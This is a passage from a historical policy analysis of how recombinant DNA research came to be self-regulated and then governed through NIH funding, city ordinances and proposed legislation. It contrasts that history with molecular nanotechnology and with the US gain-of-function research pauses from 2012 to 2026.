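Smalley had good reasons from chemistry to doubt the machines and to say that nobody had shown they would work. To claim that they could never work, he needed a much stronger argument than he gave. He may have sounded more certain than his evidence allowed because he wanted to protect the programme or reassure frightened children. Commercial interest explains the lobbying over the 2003 act better than chemistry does, since people who are confident that an idea is wrong have little to fear from a study of it, though they might still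 think the study a waste of money.

The biologists are the best evidence that an interest in funding is not a sufficient explanation. They also depended on public money and had at least as much to lose from frightening the public, but they published their worries. They were in a better position to do so, because a biologist who admitted a risk could propose a remedy, such as weaker bacteria or a safer laboratory, and then continue the research. A nanotube chemist who admitted that assemblers might be dangerous would have brought suspicion on his own research because of somebody else's project, and could have offered no testable remedy.

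### How much standing explains

Drexler's low scientific standing was partly a result of the field's immaturity. If he had built even a crude assembler, many of his critics would surely have changed their minds, whatever they thought of him.

Scientific standing still had some independent effect. The National Academy of Sciences took up the biologists' request for a study, while the Foresight Institute had to ask Congress for one and then lost control of what the study would examine. Drexler interested a senator in 1992 without the chemists' support, but political attention brought funding to the chemists' kind of nanotechnology without producing rules for his.

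Scientific standing also does not explain why sceptical biologists kept obeying the rules. Watson, Cohen and Lederberg lost a vote among colleagues in 1975, and respect for those colleagues might have led them to comply for a while. From 1976, biologists who shared their view also risked losing a grant if they ignored the rules.

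## Pressure from funders, legislators and courts

NIH used its funding to secure compliance with the NIH Guidelines. Even a biologist who thought the Guidelines pointless had a practical reason to obey them, because NIH probably paid for the laboratory.

A threat can work even if nobody carries it out. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for cases where private groups restrain themselves because they expect the government to step in otherwise. Molecular biologists had a funder with the power to punish them and a legislature that might also do so.

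### The funding lever

David Baltimore told Grace that NIH supplied more than 90 per cent of research money at the time. Sceptics could have turned to private funders, but the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute agreed to follow NIH's rules too. Baltimore was recalling this forty years later, but LeRoy Walters likewise writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most of the money was federal and that researchers knew they could lose their share if they broke the rules.

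NIH had few ways to enforce its Guidelines other than through funding. Peterson (2010) explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that NIH had no statutory power to regulate and too few staff to check on laboratories. Its parent department's lawyers warned that it could not issue "rules" in the legal sense. NIH relied on contracts instead. Each institution signed a memorandum promising to follow the Guidelines, and NIH could withdraw its funding if the institution broke that promise.

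NIH director Donald Fredrickson also saw an advantage in guidelines, which were more acceptable to scientists than regulations and easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

Organizations that took no NIH money had not agreed to follow the Guidelines, a loophole that mattered most for companies. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary over NIH from 1977, narrowed it. According to Peterson, he told the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the Guidelines. Drug companies needed this approval to sell their products, even if they took no federal grants.

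Even so, the system depended on researchers to report what they did, and the threat of losing a grant is weaker if the funder learns of a breach only from the people who committed it. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that the San Francisco researchers who used an uncertified plasmid had also failed to record it in the official logbook.

### Journals and the National Academy of Sciences

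The journals and the Academy influenced events mainly by giving a few scientists' worries official standing. Only a slim majority of the 1973 Gordon Conference participants wanted to publish their letter, but *Science* printed it that September. Berg's committee began as an informal group he had chosen himself, and the Academy then made it official and endorsed its recommendations. *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal published the call for a moratorium. Fredrickson thought the endorsement helped dispel any impression that a handful of Americans had acted on impulse.

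The Academy also held the NIH contract for the Asilomar meeting, so the organizers had to report to it. The Academy's reviewers approved the organizers' final statement before publication.

There is no sign that any journal refused to publish results from the experiments deferred under the moratorium, and while researchers kept to it there were no such results to refuse. In the summer of 1974, however, one supplier sent restriction enzymes to Maxine Singer's laboratory with a printed notice that buyers were not to use them for the deferred experiments.

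### Twenty minutes on liability

Roger Dworkin, a law professor at Indiana University, heard about the Asilomar meeting and asked Berg for a chance to speak. He got twenty minutes on the third evening, and described three ways in which the law could reach a laboratory:

- An injured person could sue the scientists or their institution.
- An injured employee could claim workers' compensation.
- The Department of Labor could regulate a laboratory as a workplace under the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

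Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, recalled that all this would have been elementary to lawyers but struck the scientists as "novel, shocking, and frightening". He was advising them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control, but many took him for an opponent of the research.

The next day, several drafters of the conference statement told Dworkin that the legal session had strongly affected it. Dworkin was not a neutral judge of his own talk, but Berg also called that evening the turning point. In Berg's account, the lawyers told James Watson that people could close down Cold Spring Harbor, the laboratory he directed, if anything went wrong. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, was disturbed that his colleagues seemed to worry more about paying damages than about giving somebody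 cancer.

The talk probably helped the participants reach agreement more than it shaped what they agreed on, because the working groups had already proposed containment schemes and Sydney Brenner had led the session on weakened bacteria the day before. But it may have affected which regulator they preferred. Richard Roblin, one of the organizers, noticed how closely people listened to the part about workplace law. The historian Sheldon Krimsky concluded that some participants became more willing to accept regulation, provided it came from NIH, which funded them, rather than from an unfamiliar department.

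### Cambridge and the courts

The threat of outside control became real in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976, when the city council held hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Singer testified that the NIH Guidelines would work, but the council banned the research for three months, later extended the ban to six months, and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The board had seven citizens from different parts of the city, a medical doctor and the city's commissioner of health and hospitals.

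After extensive public hearings, Cambridge adopted an ordinance in 1977 that added to NIH's containment requirements and provided for health monitoring. Unlike NIH, the city could regulate every laboratory within its limits, whoever funded the work. The process, led by a board made up mostly of laypeople, allowed research to continue with extra precautions, although scientists had feared that outsiders would stifle it. Other cities also passed ordinances, most of which built on the NIH Guidelines too.

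Opponents also sued, some seeking injunctions against all such experiments. Federal agencies have to publish an environmental impact statement before major actions, and NIH had issued the Guidelines without one. Science for the People, the activist group that had criticized the Asilomar meeting, sued over the omission, according to a National Library of Medicine account that Grace quotes. NIH published a draft statement in August 1976 and a final one in October 1977. The research continued, but NIH had to defend its rules to people who did not depend on its grants.

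### The federal bills of 1977 and 1978

Senator Edward Kennedy complained after Asilomar that the scientists "were making public policy" in private. In late 1975, he and two Republican senators proposed a commission to study scientific breakthroughs, including recombinant DNA. According to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, an article on Congress's responses to new biology, this was the only legislative reaction that year, and the bill failed.

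Congress took up recombinant DNA research more seriously in 1977. An interagency committee that President Ford had created, with NIH in the lead, recommended a national register of such research. Fredrickson, in *Problems of Control and Regulation*, records a critic's objection that the proposal gave industry a loophole by promising to protect companies' proprietary information. On 17 March Fredrickson was the first witness at the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's hearing on three bills, *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977). On 6 April he testified to a Senate subcommittee on federal policy (*Summary Statement*, 1977).

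Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's proposal in the Senate as S. 1217. The *Congressional Record* text accompanying the *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* describes a bill to regulate "activities involving recombinant deoxyribonucleic acid" and sets out how officials would issue binding regulations. Because the bill would have regulated the activity regardless of who funded it, it would have closed the loophole for private laboratories.

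The scientists fought hard against the legislation. They particularly disliked Kennedy's bill and feared that a federal law would let states and cities impose even stricter limits. In June, 137 delegates to that year's Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress against the bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* points out the irony that the legislation was advancing just as some of those who had first raised the alarm decided the research could be safe.

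None of the bills passed. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreements within Congress and partly to the scientists' lobbying. Berg remembered a senator from Arkansas who admitted to never getting through high-school chemistry but wanted to prohibit "the most dangerous work ever undertaken in this country". His more cynical explanation was that such talk stopped once Genentech, an early biotechnology company, was founded and sold shares, because a ban would then have cost the country money.

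The dates do not fit Berg's explanation well. Genentech was founded in 1976, before Congress took up the main bills, and first sold shares to the public in 1980, after the bills had failed. The prospect of a new industry may still have made legislators more cautious. But the timing of the reassuring evidence about laboratory bacteria fits better, because it arrived in 1977 and gave the lobbyists a much stronger argument than they would have had a year earlier.

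### Whether the threat of legislation mattered

An unsuccessful bill can still change behaviour, which makes it hard to test the "shadow of hierarchy", the idea that the threat of legislation leads people to regulate themselves. Either outcome fits the theory, because if Congress legislates, the threat was real, and if it doesn't, one can say that the threat worked. What people said before they knew the outcome is better evidence.

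Dworkin heard participants at Asilomar repeat that they had to avoid outside control, while the chairs postponed most other policy questions or ruled them out of order. Brenner warned participants that if they did nothing, the public would condemn them and legislation might follow. No bill on the subject existed at the time, so they were responding to what they expected Congress to do. In 1976, Singer wrote, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation".

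The threat probably affected the later rules more than the first ones. In late 1978, after what Walters calls gentle prodding from Califano, Fredrickson enlarged the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and brought in more outsiders. Walters describes the result as an unspoken social compact that let the committee remain the main overseer.

By 1980 a federal law had become less likely, and several Asilomar organizers wanted to make the rules voluntary. This is consistent with fear of Congress having helped to keep them committed. But by then they also had much better evidence of safety, which would have justified the same change of mind.

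### The moratorium that nobody enforced

The 1974 moratorium is hard to explain by outside pressure. No US funder made it a condition of a grant, and no law required it. Yet Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that it was "universally observed". Grace accepts this and attributes the pause overwhelmingly to informal social mechanisms.

There are some reasons for caution. Berg and Singer had both helped to organize the pause, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a quiet breach might have gone unnoticed. The moratorium had official backing in Britain, where the Medical Research Council, a government funder, essentially banned the experiments. In the United States, panels of fellow scientists judged grant applications, so a researcher who openly defied the field's leaders might have had trouble getting grants later, even without a written rule.

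Even with these qualifications, fear of NIH does not easily explain why Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, publicly promised to stop experiments he was already doing and urged his colleagues to adopt even tighter limits. Yet some of the researchers who signed NIH's memorandum about Andrew Lewis's hybrid viruses broke their word. Formal backing was evidently neither necessary for compliance nor enough to guarantee it.

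Time matters more, since the moratorium was always meant to be short. In the spring of 1976, while biologists were still waiting for the final Guidelines, a colleague warned Fredrickson that "the scientists are close to mutiny". Voluntary restraint was weakening after less than two years. The permanent rules had to bind people who had never agreed to them, including newcomers who had not been at Asilomar. Dworkin made the same point about the meeting, which he admired but thought too weak to serve as a model: "Moral suasion is wonderful, but it is not enough."

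Outside pressure therefore better explains why the rules lasted than why the biologists stopped their experiments. NIH was already paying for molecular biology in 1971, when Berg planned his experiment, and could have attached conditions then. It began writing general rules only after the scientists asked it to.

### Who could have pressed molecular nanotechnology

The advocates of molecular nanotechnology also asked for outside help, but the people they asked had little to withhold.

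| Lever | Recombinant DNA | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | NIH paid for most of the work | The federal nanotechnology programme paid for other work |
| Publication and endorsement | Leading journals and the Academy backed the call for a pause | There were no dangerous experiments to pause or publish |
| Liability | Anyone whom a laboratory infected might sue | No assembler existed that could injure anyone |
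| Legislation | Congress considered several bills to regulate the research | Congress asked for a study in 2003 and threatened no restrictions |

The insurance requirement Bill Joy proposed in 2000 depended on the same missing facts. An insurer can reward safe conduct only if a business has a risk to insure, and a company without an assembler had no reason to insure against one.

Some people in the wider nanotechnology field feared a political reaction to runaway machines, so they did feel some threat of regulation. But they could disown the machines, an option biologists did not have with recombinant DNA. The threat of regulation encourages self-governance only when the people who feel threatened are also doing the risky work.

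### If a funder had been willing to pay

If a federal agency had set aside money for experiments on molecular manufacturing in 2004, and had followed the advice of Zyvex's president, Jim Von Ehr, to require a pledge to follow the Foresight Guidelines, the guidelines would have had an official body behind them, people bound by them and a penalty for breaking them. On paper, they would have passed three of the five tests for an institution.

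The arrangement is less likely to have become a working system, because applicants would still have had nothing dangerous to submit. NIH's local committees stayed busy because they had to decide what containment each experiment needed. A nanotechnology committee would have approved everything, and the agency funding it might soon have questioned the expense. Canada has publicly funded the Ottawa experiments, but no known system of rules for assemblers has resulted.

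Funding could have helped more slowly, by paying for experiments that might have turned molecular nanotechnology from a projection into a working technology. The funding agency would then have had leverage over the research by the time there was something to regulate. It would also have needed an official willing to use that leverage. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978, although running NIH was already a full-time job.

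## Industry structure and the number of actors

NIH could control most molecular biologists through their grants because nearly all of them worked in universities. A company financed by investors could ignore that threat. People who explain the biologists' success by the structure of their field often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- A few laboratories can agree on limits, and notice who breaks them, more easily than thousands can.
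- People who are racing for a discovery or a product lose more by waiting.
- Some organizations gain from rules that outsiders can see, because the rules reassure someone whose money or consent they need.

Industry structure and the number of actors can have opposing effects on whether a field develops rules. Companies in a large, competitive industry may want rules that researchers in a tiny field may not need.

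### A small field in 1974

Recombinant DNA research began among a few groups in California that knew one another and shared materials. Herbert Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and biochemists at Stanford had developed many of the methods. Berg told Grace that when the technique emerged, nobody in the commercial laboratories knew how to use it, and most of them had no one working on it for the first five or ten years. His department ran a programme to teach them the technique. A few companies, including Eli Lilly, sent people to Asilomar. Lilly made insulin and hoped bacteria could produce it.

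The field was small, but its members competed. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, the student whose plan had alarmed Robert Pollack, made molecules in June 1972 that combined tumour-virus DNA with a plasmid. She could have become the first person to copy a foreign gene in bacteria, but she destroyed the molecules because of the possible hazard. Boyer and Stanley Cohen succeeded the next year with DNA that did not come from viruses. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with them to copy frog DNA. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after they had finished it, and was upset that his own group had lost its claim to be first.

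When Berg and Mertz held back alone, their rivals moved ahead. The 1974 moratorium applied to everyone, so biologists who obeyed it did not expect to fall behind others who had not been asked to stop. This probably made the moratorium easier to accept. It would have been harder to arrange if companies had already been spending investors' money on the same experiments.

### The patent and the race for insulin

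In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria carrying animal genes might produce insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed patents at Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent on the joining technique. Cohen submitted the paperwork to the university on 24 June, about a month before he and Boyer appeared as signers of the call for a moratorium. Stanford filed the application in November, during the moratorium.

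The patent application caused trouble before the Asilomar meeting began. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and Morrow wrote to Berg about it in January 1975. In February, Reimers described a discussion of how it would look for Stanford to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Helling later recalled asking Cohen about the application at Asilomar and said Cohen refused to discuss it. According to Yi, news of the application circulated at the meeting, but most researchers did not yet know about it. Commercial interests were therefore more present at the meeting than its participants believed, although few participants stood to profit and no company yet had a product to protect.

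Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure. In June 1976 he said Stanford would require companies licensing the technique to follow the NIH Guidelines. This was sensible because a licence can bind a company that takes no federal money. But Reimers had already conceded that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists. Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled what people did in the race that followed.

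Three groups led the race to copy the insulin gene: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, Howard Goodman's at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Boyer's company, Genentech. Boyer had founded it in April 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson. Copying the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, and each group dealt with the rules differently:

- Gilbert went to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre with a P4 laboratory.
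- Goodman's group copied the rat gene, using the plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researchers did not destroy the bacteria as soon as they discovered the breach, on 4 February 1977, but continued to work with them.
- Boyer hired chemists to build the human gene artificially. Genentech used it to make insulin in bacteria in 1978.

Boyer's method avoided both the strictest rules and the danger that had prompted them. NIH worried that pieces of natural animal DNA might contain unknown viral genes, but chemists knew the whole sequence of a gene they had built themselves. Arthur Riggs, one of those chemists, said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Competition encouraged a safer experiment in this case, but it seems to have encouraged a careless attitude toward the rules in Boyer's university laboratory. An observer who spent 95 days there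 wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

### Did companies obey more strictly than universities?

Grace reports that companies followed the NIH Guidelines more rigorously than most academic institutions did, even though the Guidelines did not bind companies and many people had expected companies to ignore them. Her evidence is mainly an interview with Berg. He thought neighbours would have picketed companies and closed them down if they had flouted the rules, because their laboratories and plants were in the middle of communities. He also said companies had more money than universities to build secure facilities. Baltimore likewise told Grace that companies felt great pressure to comply, partly from the threat of bad publicity.

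*Watch on human experiments* (1984), a news report, also says that industry had agreed to follow the procedures of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, but this does not show whether companies actually did so. The best-known violations came from universities, which had to report to NIH. Companies had no such duty, so their violations were less likely to become public. They also had a reason to keep their experiments to themselves, because NIH had only a limited ability to protect the commercial secrets they submitted, as Fredrickson acknowledged in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

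Historians have found that some companies tried to avoid local rules, which could bind them. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the industry around Boston, also describes two cases in California. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared that other communities would demand more regulation. Its rival Cetus moved its recombinant DNA work from Berkeley to neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville adopted rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped that the city would not enforce them.

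Companies also had accidents. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The company said the organism was not dangerous, but its president had to take water samples from nearby sewers.

This evidence counts against Grace's stronger statement that companies apparently always complied, but it doesn't directly refute her, since a company can avoid a city's rules and still follow NIH's. Showing that companies complied better than universities would require comparable inspection records from both, and the recollections of two leading academics are a weak substitute. Some of the compliance was also legally required. Cambridge made the NIH Guidelines compulsory in 1977, and a later version of its ordinance, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), still applied them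 to all use of recombinant DNA in the city.

### Why some companies wanted rules

Biogen at first tried to avoid regulation by spreading its laboratories across several countries. When it looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned against Cambridge because of the local biohazard committee. But Biogen's American scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the neighbouring cities had so few rules that nobody knew what they might demand. A Biogen executive wrote that in Cambridge the battle over regulation had already been fought.

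Biogen's letter to the city revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its own ordinance in 1978. According to Scheffler, the company helped the city revive the ordinance and extend it to manufacturing. Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but resisted a full annual review of its permit because the city could then have shut down an expensive plant at any time. In April 1981 the council voted eight to one for the new ordinance, which required an annual inspection instead of the review. Biogen's lawyer had told The Harvard Crimson (1980) that there was "a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge".

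Another company, the Genetics Institute, first chose a building in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the company gave up after the city refused a permit and seemed ready to prohibit the research altogether. It then moved to Boston, where residents organized against it and the company had to wait while the city wrote new rules. It settled in Cambridge in 1982.

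Lenders gave companies a further reason to want rules. Investors would pay for research, but companies needed bank loans for buildings. A laboratory could cost four times as much as standard office space and was hard to convert to other uses, so a bank could lose money if neighbours stopped a half-finished project. Banks and landlords therefore asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the approval process. By the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, was offering towns a model ordinance based largely on Cambridge's. Ninety communities in the Boston area had recombinant DNA rules by 2024.

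Scheffler gives strong evidence of why companies preferred settled rules to unsettled ones, but does not show that the rules drew them to Cambridge. Biogen's own documents list the universities first among its reasons for locating there, and Genentech flourished in California under looser local rules. Companies wanted predictability rather than strictness. Their model ordinance left decisions to a local health board instead of public hearings, which reduced the chance that frightened residents would block a project.

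In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler says that calls for local regulation once came from left-wing activists and populist mayors, but later came from the biotechnology council and property developers. By then few people feared recombinant DNA itself. Companies gave the rules a second purpose and supporters with money, which helps explain why towns kept adopting them after the original worry had faded.

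### Commercial promise and the end of the proposed bans

Berg thought that commercial promise also ended Congress's interest in a ban, though the bills failed before Genentech sold any shares to the public. Fredrickson counted twelve bills in that Congress and recorded that legislators gradually lost enthusiasm for them during 1977 and 1978, after scientists appealed against the bills.

Berg's explanation fits Cambridge better. In 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, led the opposition to Harvard's planned laboratory, and in 1981 he cast the only vote against the new ordinance. But the city had been losing factories, and a 1980 state law that limited property taxes made new businesses more valuable to it. According to the Genetics Institute's chief executive, Vellucci told him privately in 1982 that he would "roast" the company at the public hearing but wanted it in the city. The next year, at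 the opening of Biogen's pilot plant, Vellucci joked that the company's treasurer was on the way to deliver its taxes.

Vellucci eventually welcomed the companies, but Cambridge kept its rules. Commercial promise therefore weakened support for a ban but not for regulation. Politicians who want an industry's jobs have a reason to permit its work, and rules let them do so while telling worried voters that someone is checking it.

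### Whether a larger field could have agreed

Grace quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would be "far harder to achieve today" because the community was far larger and competition, heightened by commercial pressure, was more intense.

Arithmetic supports his point about size. If each laboratory has a 99 per cent chance of keeping to a moratorium, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them comply is about 90 per cent with ten laboratories, about 37 per cent with 100, and less than 1 per cent with 500. These figures are only an illustration, because real laboratories influence one another. But if a single escape could be catastrophic, every laboratory has to comply, and each additional one makes that less likely.

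The insulin race supports his point about competition. About two years after Asilomar, a leading laboratory used an uncertified plasmid, and Gilbert later took his work abroad.

Rees was writing about voluntary agreement, however, and growth is less of a problem for an institution that can require compliance. NIH did not need every new biologist to share the views of the Asilomar participants, because it could attach the same condition to each new grant. Cambridge did not have to persuade each new company either.

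Berg drew a similar lesson in 2008, advising publicly funded scientists to agree with the public on regulation early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". The evidence supports him on establishing rules early. In 1975 biologists could propose strict limits without threatening anyone's sales, which would have been harder five years later. But he was too pessimistic about what companies do afterwards. Once NIH wrote rules and cities adopted them, many companies found it useful to keep them, though they might never have written such rules themselves.

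### Almost no companies to regulate

Molecular nanotechnology had few actors and little commercial activity, the conditions that supposedly helped the biologists. Only twelve people attended the workshop that drafted the Foresight Guidelines, and Khushf knew of just one company, Zyvex, that aimed to build assemblers. If small numbers were enough, an institution should have been easier to create in this field than in biology. The drafters agreed on a text, which Zyvex endorsed, but it restricted nobody's current work, and a small field makes agreement easier only if its members have something to give up.

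Molecular nanotechnology also lacked the commercial support that later helped preserve the biologists' rules. Biogen wanted a settled ordinance because it had to finance a building where it would grow bacteria that its neighbours feared. A bank considering a loan to an assembler company in 2000 would have worried first about whether the machine would ever work, and only much later about public opposition.

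Companies that made nanomaterials had products, customers and investors to protect, but rules about runaway machines would have drawn attention to a fear that had nothing to do with those products. Biogen could not deny that it grew engineered bacteria, so it needed a way to show that it grew them safely. A company that made carbon nanotubes could truthfully say that its product did not copy itself, which cost less than following rules for machines that did. Nanomaterials companies therefore had a commercial reason to distance themselves from such machines, and the NanoBusiness Alliance did this for the whole industry when it lobbied against a federal study of molecular manufacturing.

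The Foresight Guidelines were mainly about self-replicating machines. Nanotube companies that wanted to reassure the public might have found rules about inhaled particles more useful, since workers and customers could reasonably ask about that risk.

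## Visible incidents and the gain-of-function pauses

Recombinant DNA had harmed nobody when NIH issued its rules in 1976, so governments do not always wait for a technology to cause a visible accident before regulating it. Defenders of the incident explanation can argue that earlier accidents with viruses, not recombinant DNA, had already frightened people. The years since 2011 offer a better test because researchers and US officials have repeatedly halted or restricted work on dangerous pathogens, usually after an accident or an alarming result.

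### What stood in for an accident

From 1955 manufacturers grew polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells. In 1960 researchers found an unknown virus, which they named SV40, in some of the cells, and it soon proved to cause tumours in hamsters. Millions of people had already received contaminated doses. From 1961 federal regulators required new batches to be free of the virus but did not recall the old ones, so some people received contaminated vaccine until about 1963. In 2002 the Institute of Medicine judged the evidence inadequate to say whether the contaminated vaccine had caused any cancer.

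When Paul Berg proposed to put SV40 genes into gut bacteria, his colleagues therefore already knew that a monkey virus could reach the public unnoticed. The contamination probably helps explain why the alarm began over his experiment and not over one with a harmless frog gene. It does not explain the timing of the rules well, because scientists had known about it for a decade when Robert Pollack telephoned Berg. Its main regulatory result was stricter testing by the agency that already licensed vaccines.

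In 1977, while Congress was considering bills on recombinant DNA, a strain of influenza reappeared after an absence of about twenty years and spread around the world. Its genes nearly matched those of strains from around 1950, which is hard to explain if the virus had been circulating and mutating all that time. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory freezer or a vaccine trial. Hardly anyone blamed a laboratory at the time, which would explain why the outbreak seems to have had no effect on the recombinant DNA debate.

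### Six measures in fourteen years

Gain-of-function research, as discussed here, may make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. Virologists who do it hope to learn which natural strains threaten people and to prepare vaccines and drugs. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape and start a pandemic. Since 2012, there have been six main attempts to restrict such work in the United States.

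| Measure | Who ordered it | What it covered | Projects affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 moratorium | 39 influenza researchers | Making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible among mammals | No official count | The researchers lifted it in January 2013 |
| 2014 funding pause | The White House and the health department | New federal money for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | 21 halted, 10 of them later exempted | NIH lifted it in December 2017 |
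| 2017 framework | The health department | Extra review of enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic | A handful reviewed | The 2026 policy replaced it |
| 2024 policy | The White House science office | A wider range of pathogen research | None known | A new president ordered its replacement a day before it was due to start |
| 2025 order | President Trump | Federally funded work with any of seven dangerous outcomes, and much foreign research | More than 40 suspended | NIH kept the pause until the 2026 policy's review system was ready |
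| 2026 policy | The White House science office | A permanent funding ban, with review of borderline work | Depends on how agencies apply it | Review due at least every four years |

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported laboratory versions of H5N1 that could spread between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Nobody caught the laboratory versions, but the results led to the first gain-of-function pause. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to this research, which they later extended to a year.

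This looks much like the moratorium of 1974, since the researchers stopped their own work, named a narrow class of experiments and asked for a public discussion. But the flu researchers already had a federal committee, which the biologists of 1974 had to ask for. This was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which dates from 2004 (NSABB, 2016). The board had asked journals to leave key details out of the two papers, but withdrew its objection after the authors revised them. In March 2012 the government also issued rules for "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate research whose results could help someone do harm. The rules covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of dangerous outcome.

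When the researchers ended their moratorium, they said that work in the United States or with American funding should still wait for official conditions. The conditions came within a month. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two documents on 21 February 2013, with new policies for H5N1 and other agents. The biologists of the 1970s had waited two years for the NIH Guidelines, but by 2013 the funding agencies could add conditions to an existing system of grants and local committees.

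### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out anthrax bacteria that its staff wrongly believed were dead, possibly exposing dozens of workers. In July a government scientist found forgotten, decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a cold room on NIH's campus. The CDC then revealed that it had shipped a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1 to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. Nobody fell ill in any of these cases.

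That October the White House paused new funding for research that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said the pause had halted 21 projects, and NIH made exceptions for ten of them.

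None of the three accidents involved gain-of-function research. They were still a reasonable cause for concern about it, because if the government's own high-security laboratories could lose track of smallpox, a laboratory could also lose control of an enhanced flu virus. The government could have responded by improving its inventories without pausing the research. But critics of gain-of-function research, among them the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, had been campaigning for limits before the pause, so they had a proposal ready when the accidents led officials to look for one.

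The accidents also led to reviews of the rules for all dangerous pathogens. According to Wolinetz's (2024) Senate testimony, the White House asked an expert panel on security and a committee on select agents to evaluate the system and recommend improvements. Meanwhile, the biosecurity board studied gain-of-function research and advised that only a small part of it needed extra oversight.

The health department followed this advice in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause. From then on, if a funding agency thought a proposal might create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it was to refer the proposal to a departmental panel that would weigh risks against benefits. Referral was the weak point in this process. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful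 of experiments and let nearly all of them proceed unchanged. Critics say NIH never referred the coronavirus experiments it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH has maintained that they did not meet the definition that required referral.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

By 2022 several overlapping policies applied to pathogen research, and the Congressional Research Service (2022) suggested that Congress consider whether a single policy, aligned across agencies, would work better. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy tried to create one in May 2024, with a policy that superseded the dual-use rules of 2012 and 2014 and the 2017 framework. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan on bat viruses, which were only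 distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19.

The 2024 policy pleased people on both sides to an unusual degree. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, complaining mainly that the public would learn too little about the research under review. Scientists who feared for useful virus research were largely optimistic too. But institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, and the presidency changed in that time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it, and two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for applying it.

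The White House's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also called for agencies to suspend such research in the United States until the Office of Science and Technology Policy had written a new policy. The order defined the research by seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. These closely follow the outcomes listed in the 2012 dual-use rules, where they were grounds for extra review rather than for ending funding.

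In June NIH told grant recipients that it would terminate the foreign projects and suspend the domestic ones. Few people were satisfied with the first suspensions. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, and reported that an NIH official had flagged another 172. ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, protested on behalf of 40 organizations that NIH had stopped work long recognized as essential to public health.

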